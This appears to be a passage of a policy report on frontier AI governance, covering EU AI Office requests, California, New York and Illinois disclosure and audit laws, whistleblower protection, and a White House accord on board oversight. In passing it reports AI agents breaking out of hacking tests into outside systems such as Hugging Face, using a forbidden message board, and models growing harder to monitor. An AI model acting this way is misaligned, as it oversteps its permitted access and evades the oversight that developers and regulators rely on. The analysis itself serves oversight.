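Banking regulators began to address risk culture after the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, published guidance on assessing it. The guidance lists four indicators: tone from the top, accountability, open communication and challenge, and incentives. Three of them appear almost unchanged at the top of the Code's list, and Measure 8.1 covers the fourth, accountability. But the Board wrote its guidance for supervisors who already met banks' directors and managers regularly, and told them not to use the indicators as a checklist.

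The Dutch central bank had started earlier, in 2011, and went further than most. It hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its bank examiners. They read documents, surveyed and interviewed staff, and sat in on board meetings to see how directors made decisions. An observer can notice things the minutes won't show, such as a chief executive speaking first and nobody disagreeing afterwards. Directors may behave better while someone is watching, but it's difficult for them to fake a habit of disagreement during a single meeting.

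Serious misconduct still occurred under this kind of supervision. In 2018 the Dutch bank ING paid €775 million to settle a criminal case over its failure to stop customers laundering money between 2010 and 2016. Most of those years fell after the central bank began its work on culture. Prosecutors concluded that ING had put business ahead of compliance. One case is not enough to judge whether the programme was useless, since supervisors examined particular boards and problems rather than everything a bank did, and nobody can count any scandals they prevented.

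Supervisors' assessments have been mixed. Many participants in a review published by Starling Insights, whose parent company sells tools for measuring culture, thought that focusing on tone from the top was necessary but had had limited success. Some described difficulties in using pay to change behaviour, and participants saw both opportunities and problems in rules that hold individual managers accountable. The limited success of tone from the top is discouraging for AI, because leaders' messages are among the easiest items on the Code's list for a company to produce.

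Australia's experience suggests that financial consequences can make a finding about culture harder to ignore. In 2018 an inquiry ordered by the country's banking regulator found that years of high profits had encouraged widespread complacency at Commonwealth Bank. The regulator made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. It removed half of that requirement in 2020 and the rest in 2022, as an independent reviewer reported progress on the bank's reforms. The bank therefore had a financial reason to satisfy the reviewer, though the reviewer could verify completed tasks more easily than changed attitudes.

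### Can a regulator require a culture?

Sceptics expect that a legal duty will mainly generate paperwork. *Risk Culture Calls to Action*, from the international accountants' body ACCA, argues that a "tick the box" approach cannot replace risk management. It quotes Roger Miles, a behavioural science specialist, who describes a "parent-child dynamic" in which rules treat staff as people to control rather than adults with ethical views. An engineer who has filled in every required form may feel less responsible for a danger the forms don't cover.

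Regulatory scrutiny can also make survey answers less reliable. An anonymous survey is fairly informative while nobody has a reason to manipulate it. But if a low score could prompt a regulator to intervene, managers have a reason to tell their teams what is at stake, and employees who own shares have a reason to answer generously. The correlations in safety-climate research come mostly from surveys without that pressure.

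The case for regulation is that a company's culture depends partly on arrangements a regulator can inspect. Although a regulator cannot make an executive welcome bad news, it can ask who received a complaint, whether that person was responsible for the launch date, how long the answer took and whether the employee was later dismissed. In the OpenAI case, a regulator asking these questions would have found the executives' reply about release schedules fairly quickly. A written duty also helps a safety manager who wants a larger budget or an independent reporting line, because the manager can say that the company has promised it.

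The sceptics seem right about a regulator that only collects documents. Supervising culture is more promising if the regulator talks to staff, reads some of the original complaints, and uses a bad finding as a reason to investigate further rather than as a score. This takes many skilled people, and the AI Office has few. Its AI safety unit had about 40 staff, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Code's drafters had recommended 100.

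### The AI Office's first four months

Companies' public accounts of how they comply contain little about culture. OpenAI's account is its Frontier Governance Framework, which critics consider weaker than its older Preparedness Framework. xAI's position is more doubtful. In July 2026, about a year after xAI signed the safety chapter, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers reported that the company had no audit or oversight body. If they were right, xAI did not have the arrangement described in Measure 8.1, although it may have told the AI Office about other arrangements that it had not published.

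The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests had gone to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close contact with several. The questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, what companies did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored released models. Virkkunen did not mention board oversight or risk culture. Companies must answer, and ignoring a second request can itself lead to a fine.

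The agents' attacks on outside organisations soon became the main subject. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

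黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both answered two rounds of questions by 25 November, and that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a fine. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

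An investigation may fail because the Act exempts research and testing, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that it does apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, and noted that Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Signatories of the Code have promised to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission can fine companies for breaking the Act, not the Code, so that promise may not help the Commission if Scannell is right.

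The Code also requires a signatory to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, so it would have had until 25 July to report. Staff had seen agents using a forbidden message board in late May, but the deadline does nothing to bring such early signs to anyone's attention, because it starts only when the company knows of a breach. The Code does require companies to track information about what could lead up to a serious incident, and its fifth sign of a healthy culture is that they act on internal reports. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI and overcomes the exemption, it could ask for the two employees' e-mails and the executives' replies.

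## State disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies send their full frameworks to a regulator and publish at most a summary. Three American states rely more on publication. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law applies from January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

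New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording. All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

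### What companies must publish and report

The statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection against theft and the use of models inside the company. Another of the ten is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation". The law leaves the content of those practices to the company, which could name a strong board committee or a single executive. It does not require internal audit or mention safety culture, both of which the EU Code covers. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list but requires companies to describe their approach "in detail".

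A large developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A large developer that released a model without one today, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would risk a fine in California.

A developer does not have to publish a report on a model that stays inside the company, but it sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

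Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The ordinary deadlines and the other main differences between the laws are as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
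| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident happened | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident happened |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
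| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois give companies less time than California to report incidents, and the reporting period can begin before a company is certain that one has occurred. All three states exempt the reports from freedom of information requests, so the public will not see them. The states will instead publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

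Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own framework risked little beyond damage to its reputation. In California, the attorney general can now sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The law holds these developers to the rules they publish, so it doesn't need to define a safe score on a hacking test.

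In the earlier example, the official score was 52 per cent, and the company could argue that its framework did not cover the engineer's unofficial run. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. The attorney general would have a fairly simple case if the official score had been 63 per cent, above the framework's limit, and the company had released the model anyway.

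The ban on misleading statements may be more useful here. It prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. A company that published the 52 and knowingly left out the 63 could violate this rule even if it had fully followed its framework. Its defence would be that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

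The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and is far less than the EU can impose. It would hardly affect a decision about a major release at a company of Anthropic's size.

Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to breach its framework, shareholders of a Delaware company could bring a claim against directors who deliberately ignore a breach. Such a claim could have larger consequences than the fine.

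### The incentive to promise little

If the law penalizes a company only for breaking its own promises, its lawyers have good reason to advise making fewer of them. They can also change "we will pause" to "we may consider pausing", which makes a breach hard to prove. A careful company with a demanding framework then carries more legal risk than a careless one with a vague framework.

Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their more ambitious ones. For the new laws, OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that breaks its older, voluntary policy can argue that the law covers only the newer document. That might fail, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing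 catastrophic risk, and both older policies seem to fit. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a company says about its voluntary policy.

The laws partly protect against empty frameworks. A company must address all ten subjects, so it can't leave out internal use or theft. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make weakening a promise embarrassing, provided readers can tell what the company weakened.

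Readers often can't tell from a company's own account of a framework revision which commitments changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. It counted a material change as disclosed only if someone who read just the company's account would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. By that test, 64 per cent of the changes were undisclosed. The figure falls to 30 per cent under a more lenient test, which gives credit when the company mentions at least the general type of commitment. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left out 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of improvements.

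These figures depend on many judgements about what counts as material. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries, but no second person coded them independently. The study also includes revisions from before SB 53 took effect, so it can't establish that the law caused companies to retreat from their promises. Even so, the study shows that a justification is a weak safeguard, because a company can explain its general reasons at length without listing every promise it has changed.

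Zhu proposes that the law require a list of the changes in each revision. This would take little effort, and Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy whenever it revises its Responsible Scaling Policy. xAI had published no account of the changes for any of its four revisions in the collection. Companies had also replaced nine files with altered text while keeping the same web address or version number. Readers also need the old text to check a list of changes. Anthropic's compliance framework includes an itemised history of four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier ones, so readers have to trust its description of the changes.

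Reputation could also discourage a company from promising too little, since customers, recruits and journalists can compare frameworks. The evidence suggests that this works up to a point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and business. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index suggests that they share a reason to avoid a low score but have little reason to seek a high one. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. The index has changed its questions and its list of companies over time, so greater secrecy may not explain all of the fall.

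Another California disclosure law, AB 2013, has also had discouraging results. It requires companies to describe the data they use to train generative AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a short document containing general statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. A reader would learn little about any particular model from either document.

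A legal minimum would deal with the incentive more directly. If the law required certain tests and protections of every large developer, a company could not avoid them by leaving them out of its framework. The EU Code does some of this for its signatories. American legislators have been more cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In New York, the final act dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

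Publishing even modest promises has some value. Employees, journalists and the attorney general can compare the published text with the company's conduct, and the company cannot quietly deny that it made a promise. But the laws work best against companies that have already made clear commitments, and the companies that most need such laws have probably not done so.

### Protection for employees who report

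The American advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, the attorney general's suspicions and tips from whistleblowers. Protecting employees is therefore central to the law.

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the *Right to Warn* letter that whistleblower protection covers only illegal conduct. A developer may not forbid or punish a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. The law also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53, including by breaking its own framework.

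This protection has two limits. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in the example, who found the higher score while investigating an unrelated fault, might not qualify. Such an employee could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but would have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no rule. Second, the protection covers only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside researchers, so it would not clearly have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR before OpenAI dismissed him.

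In a lawsuit over retaliation, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss someone for a warning and cite a minor breach of confidentiality as the reason. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees.

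Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and any action it has taken. Boeing's employees often received no such updates. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though no report goes to an officer or director accused in it.

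This may be the most useful rule for boards in the three laws. It gives worried staff a regular route to directors and makes it harder for directors to argue later that they never knew. Its weakness is that reports can take three months to reach directors, which is long enough to train and release a model. The law also lets the company decide how much of each report to share.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's requirements for monthly updates to whistleblowers and quarterly reports to directors, along with its ban on retaliation. It leaves out California's special burden of proof and rules on court orders. It also gives individuals no new right to sue, so employees in Illinois would have to sue under the state's general whistleblower law.

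### The testing incidents of 2026

Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' real systems during tests, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. The legal definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and may not cover such events.

Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model and no one was killed or injured, the company would not have to report the theft under this heading. Loss of control of a model also counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk is reportable too, but the laws define such a risk by thresholds of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage.

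An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than that can qualify only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside a test designed to produce it. A company could argue that an agent that broke out of a hacking test was trying to finish its task, not to deceive anyone. A regulator could answer that the test was meant to produce hacking inside a closed environment, not an escape from it. Both readings are reasonable, and this ambiguity is a serious flaw because companies have 72 hours to decide whether the rule applies.

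Because the incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies filed one. The public learned what happened from company announcements, and the companies largely controlled their timing and content. None of the three laws created a common public form for Anthropic, Google and Meta to report when they first noticed the problem, how many systems were affected, and whom they told. Without those facts, it is hard to judge which company responded best. Even the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for such basic facts in November.

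Voluntary disclosure also puts transparent companies at a disadvantage, because a company that searches its records and reports five intrusions looks worse than one that does not search. A shared definition of an incident that covered any unauthorised entry into an outside system, with a short public notice for each case, would reduce this disadvantage. However, a company could still avoid finding incidents by not looking for them.

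### What an auditor can check

Illinois tries to address some of these problems by requiring each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a step from documents written by developers to independent verification.

How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor examines. Stelling and colleagues note that an auditor can check procedure, test safeguards or ask whether the company assessed its risks correctly. In the hacking example, an auditor checking procedure would confirm that staff ran the official test, recorded the result of 52 and sent the papers to the right executive. An auditor checking the assessment itself would ask whether the test was hard enough, and might find the 63 by giving the model better tools.

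The Illinois audit is mostly about procedure. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material departures and recommends improvements. The law also requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. A developer that promises only a weak test in its framework can pass the audit by running that test.

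The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the responsible senior staff enough power. Of the requirements in the three laws, this comes closest to an examination of governance in practice. A good auditor could use it to ask whether the person in charge of safety has ever delayed a release and what happened afterwards, though a timid auditor could describe only the formal reporting structure.

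The law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of everything the company has published under the act. It doesn't expressly mention testing the models or interviewing staff in private. The company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder to compare thousands of pages of logs or return to a suspicious result.

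Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have staff or contractors with expertise in frontier model safety and must disclose conflicts of interest. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year. An auditor who hopes to keep the work therefore has a reason to play down a serious failing. Having the state assign auditors, or requiring developers to explain why they replaced one, would weaken that incentive.

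Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, and the copy it must send the state is also redacted. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider with a legal right to see the complete documents. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored includes a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The Illinois rule partly makes up for this, but it applies to the yearly audit and not to the specialists who test a model before its release. Those specialists still depend on the developer for access and on their contracts for permission to publish.

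Several developers have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. This voluntary promise would not exempt them from Illinois's law, because Illinois lets companies follow a federal rule instead only if that rule requires audits at least as strict as the state's.

### The case for secrecy

Some information about frontier models is dangerous to publish. A description of the prompts that defeated a safeguard helps other attackers, and a detailed account of a company's defences helps anyone who wants to steal a model. Criminals may also choose a model because of its high hacking score.

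Companies also have commercial reasons to resist disclosure. One objection in a legal challenge to AB 2013, California's training data law, was that disclosure would give outsiders a "roadmap" to how companies like xAI develop their models. A company has less reason to invest in an expensive method if rivals can copy it from a public report, and that could apply to safety research as well as products.

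Public disclosure may also make companies less candid. Engineers may write more cautiously if they expect every internal assessment to become public, and managers may choose not to commission tests whose results could embarrass them. This is a fair argument for keeping incident reports confidential at first, so that the state can learn about a problem early, before the company's lawyers have revised the account.

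These arguments support keeping some details secret, but not a whole subject. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine models that companies use internally to speed up AI research and that outsiders can barely observe. They divide the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each. They intend the results to guide both public documents and private reports to regulators, so companies could still give regulators details that are too sensitive to publish.

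Governance information is the easiest of the four to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning which executive approved a release, whether the board discussed it beforehand, or how many safety complaints staff made that year. These facts also have little commercial value. A developer can reasonably redact the technical details of a failed safeguard and still publish the dates when it discovered the failure and told its directors.

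## The White House accord and founder-controlled companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controlling frontier models. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The state laws let a company design its own governance, but the accord commits each signatory to a specific structure headed by an independent board committee. At three of the six companies, founders hold enough votes to choose the directors who would sit on that committee.

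### Four layers of control

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives who signed: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February, so later announcements list SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

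The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and calls for four layers of controls and audits. In the first, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check. In the fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

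This resembles the three lines model with a board above it, and it would be a large change for some signatories. SaferAI gave Meta, Nvidia and xAI no marks for oversight. But none of the layers deals with culture. On the day of the signing, The New York Times published its story about the two OpenAI employees whose warnings had gone unheeded. The accord would not have required any executive to answer them.

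### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

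The auditor is therefore due up to a month before the standards it may have to check, and it has no deadline for finishing. The committee meeting is the only item that would require directors to examine what management has done, and the only one that the companies merely aim for.

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has little formal power over the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, and another official is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches and other incidents. The task force's leaders told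 companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". But the leaders did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

### What the accord leaves undefined

The accord does not define independence for the auditor or the directors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it now examines, or might agree to leave the largest risks out of its study. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but her objection is still valid. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover an accounting firm that knows little about models or a technical laboratory that has never examined a company's management.

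Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties, and have their work independently reviewed. She also points to a new service that combines an established audit of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Frequent tests would suit companies that release several models a year, but signatories do not have to buy such a thorough service.

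Stock exchanges define which directors count as independent. Nasdaq's rules exclude executives, their close relatives and most people the company has recently paid more than $120,000 in a year, not counting directors' fees. They do not exclude a founder's friend, or someone who owes the seat to the founder's votes. Delaware judges look more closely at personal ties. In *Marchand*, the ice cream case, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that one director could judge the chief executive impartially, because he owed his career to the executive's family, which had also helped get a college building named after him.

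The accord also promises that the four layers will give the public confidence, but none of them requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. The roadmap due in December is the only commitment in the schedule that companies must announce. A company could receive a damning audit report and show it only to three directors.

### Who holds the votes

The founders of Meta and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold shares with ten votes each, which let them control their companies while owning far less than half of the equity. Zuckerberg, for example, owned about 13 per cent of Meta in 2025 but held about 61 per cent of the votes.

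| Company | Founders' votes | Board committee with a related remit | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61 per cent in 2025 | A committee for audit and risk, and another for privacy | Management; the framework gives the board no power over releases |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, slightly more than half between them in 2025 | A risk and compliance committee, promised in a 2025 legal settlement | An "appropriate governance function" that Google DeepMind does not name |
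| SpaceX | Elon Musk, close to 80 per cent before it bought xAI | Reviewers found no oversight body at xAI in July 2026 | Reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI |

None of these committees is clearly an AI safety committee. Alphabet agreed to create its new committee to settle a shareholder suit over breaches of competition law, and promised to keep that reform and others for at least four years. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium had proposed that Alphabet add AI to the charter of its audit and compliance committee, but the board opposed the proposal and shareholders voted it down.

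The other three signatories are governed differently. Huang owns less than 4 per cent of Nvidia, where every share has one vote, so other shareholders could outvote him. A foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

### Why a committee can advise but not bind

Suppose Meta sets up a committee of three independent directors with written authority to hold back a model. The committee learns of the engineer's higher score in the earlier hacking example and orders management to wait.

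The committee's authority comes from the full board, which can normally narrow a committee's powers or dissolve it by majority vote. Shareholders elect the directors every year and can usually remove them between elections. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has more votes than all the other shareholders together. If he wants the release to go ahead, he can try to persuade the committee, ask the rest of the board to overrule it, or replace the directors who object. Under Delaware law, a majority shareholder can often remove directors by signing a document, without waiting for a meeting.

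Until Zuckerberg does one of these things, Meta's managers have to follow the order. The committee can therefore bind everyone at the company except Zuckerberg. He is also the person most likely to want the release, because he is both chief executive and controlling shareholder.

Mark Zuckerberg would rarely need to remove a director, because directors who know he can reverse an order will tend to object only when they expect him to give way. The Wall Street Journal reported that when he agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, the board "was told, not consulted". Shareholders have not been able to restrain him either. In several years, most of the votes he did not control favoured giving every share one vote, but the proposal failed each time.

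Advice from such a committee can still influence a founder. If a director of a public company resigns over a disagreement about how it is run, the company must disclose this within four business days and publish any letter the director writes about it. Employees, journalists and prosecutors would all read a letter explaining that the founder had overruled a safety warning. Directors also owe their duties to the company rather than to the person who elected them, and if a founder ignored them before a disaster, that would be strong evidence in a lawsuit. These are good reasons for a founder to listen, but they depend on his fear of the consequences, and a founder who is confident that the model is safe may not expect any.

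Alphabet's committee would be in a stronger position than Meta's. Pichai, the chief executive, does not control the votes, so the committee could overrule him and keep its seats as long as the founders supported it or stayed out of the dispute. Neither Page nor Brin holds a majority alone, so if they split, the other shareholders would decide. But if both founders want to win the AI race as much as management does, the committee would be no stronger than Meta's.

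SpaceX is the hardest case. Musk is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, as Zuckerberg is, but with a larger majority. The company moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets large companies bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they own a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3 per cent. Very few investors own that much of a company as valuable as SpaceX. A committee there would have less help from the threat of litigation, and xAI has almost no safety governance for it to build on.

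### What would make a committee harder to override

Meta has already accepted some limits on its founder's power over privacy. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion for breaking an earlier promise about users' privacy. The settlement required an independent privacy committee on the board. An independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members, and removing them takes a supermajority. The privacy committee approves the officers who run the privacy programme, and only the committee can dismiss them. An outside assessor reports directly to the committee every quarter. Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying, and faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely.

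A safety committee could copy most of this. Fixed terms would help if founders could remove directors only for misconduct. If a committee's three members served three-year terms ending in different years, a founder who wanted to replace a majority of them would have to wait for two elections. That is a long time in AI development, but the founder could still ask the board to abolish the committee. The company's charter would therefore have to protect the committee's existence and powers as well as its members' seats.

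A majority shareholder can often change the charter, so the charter would also need a voting threshold that the founder cannot reach alone. A two-thirds threshold would be enough at Meta, where Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes, but not at SpaceX if Musk still has close to 80 per cent. A separate class of shares that elects the committee's members, like the one held by Anthropic's trust, would be safer there.

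Direct access to auditors has a precedent in financial reporting. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required the audit committees of listed companies to hire, pay and oversee the external auditor themselves, and to have a way to receive anonymous complaints about accounting. The accord lets the board committee receive auditors' reports but does not give it control over who the auditors are or what they examine. If management makes those choices, the committee may receive reports that are accurate but don't cover the danger. The committee should also be able to meet the auditors without executives in the room.

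Public reports would make it harder for a founder to ignore the committee. Each year the committee could publish how many releases it reviewed, how many it asked to delay, and whether management or the controlling shareholder overruled it. The company's rules could also bar the release of any model above a danger threshold without the committee's written approval. A founder could still overrule the committee, but he would have to take a visible step rather than rely on the directors to keep quiet.

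The privacy committee's history is a reason for some caution. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had not fully complied with the order, and cited gaps that the independent assessor had found in the privacy programme. The arrangement gave the regulator good evidence but did not by itself produce the behaviour it wanted. Facebook also accepted the committee to settle a case, and OpenAI gave its safety committee binding authority while two attorneys general were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring. Founders seldom limit their own power unless refusing would have serious consequences, and the accord gives nobody the authority to impose them.

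### The case for a voluntary promise

Speed is the best argument for the accord. Executives can revise a promise faster than legislators can amend a law, which matters when the dangers change every few months. The companies signed the accord about ten weeks after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and they are due to have auditors within another three months or so. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made the chamber's earlier proposals obsolete.

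The accord could also become the basis for a law. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its text: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". State legislators have so far mostly passed bills that mirror what companies already do, so getting six companies to hire auditors now could make a federal audit requirement easier to pass later. But legislators could also copy the accord's gaps, and if companies buy narrow audits in 2027, those may become the legal standard.

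People involved in the accord disagreed about how much remained to be done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Zuckerberg also called it a start. If the administration takes Sacks's view, the accord may not lead to any later law.

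### The case against

The accord has no penalties, and no one enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the danger. He said the race drives developers to make unsafe decisions and that the American public bears the consequences.

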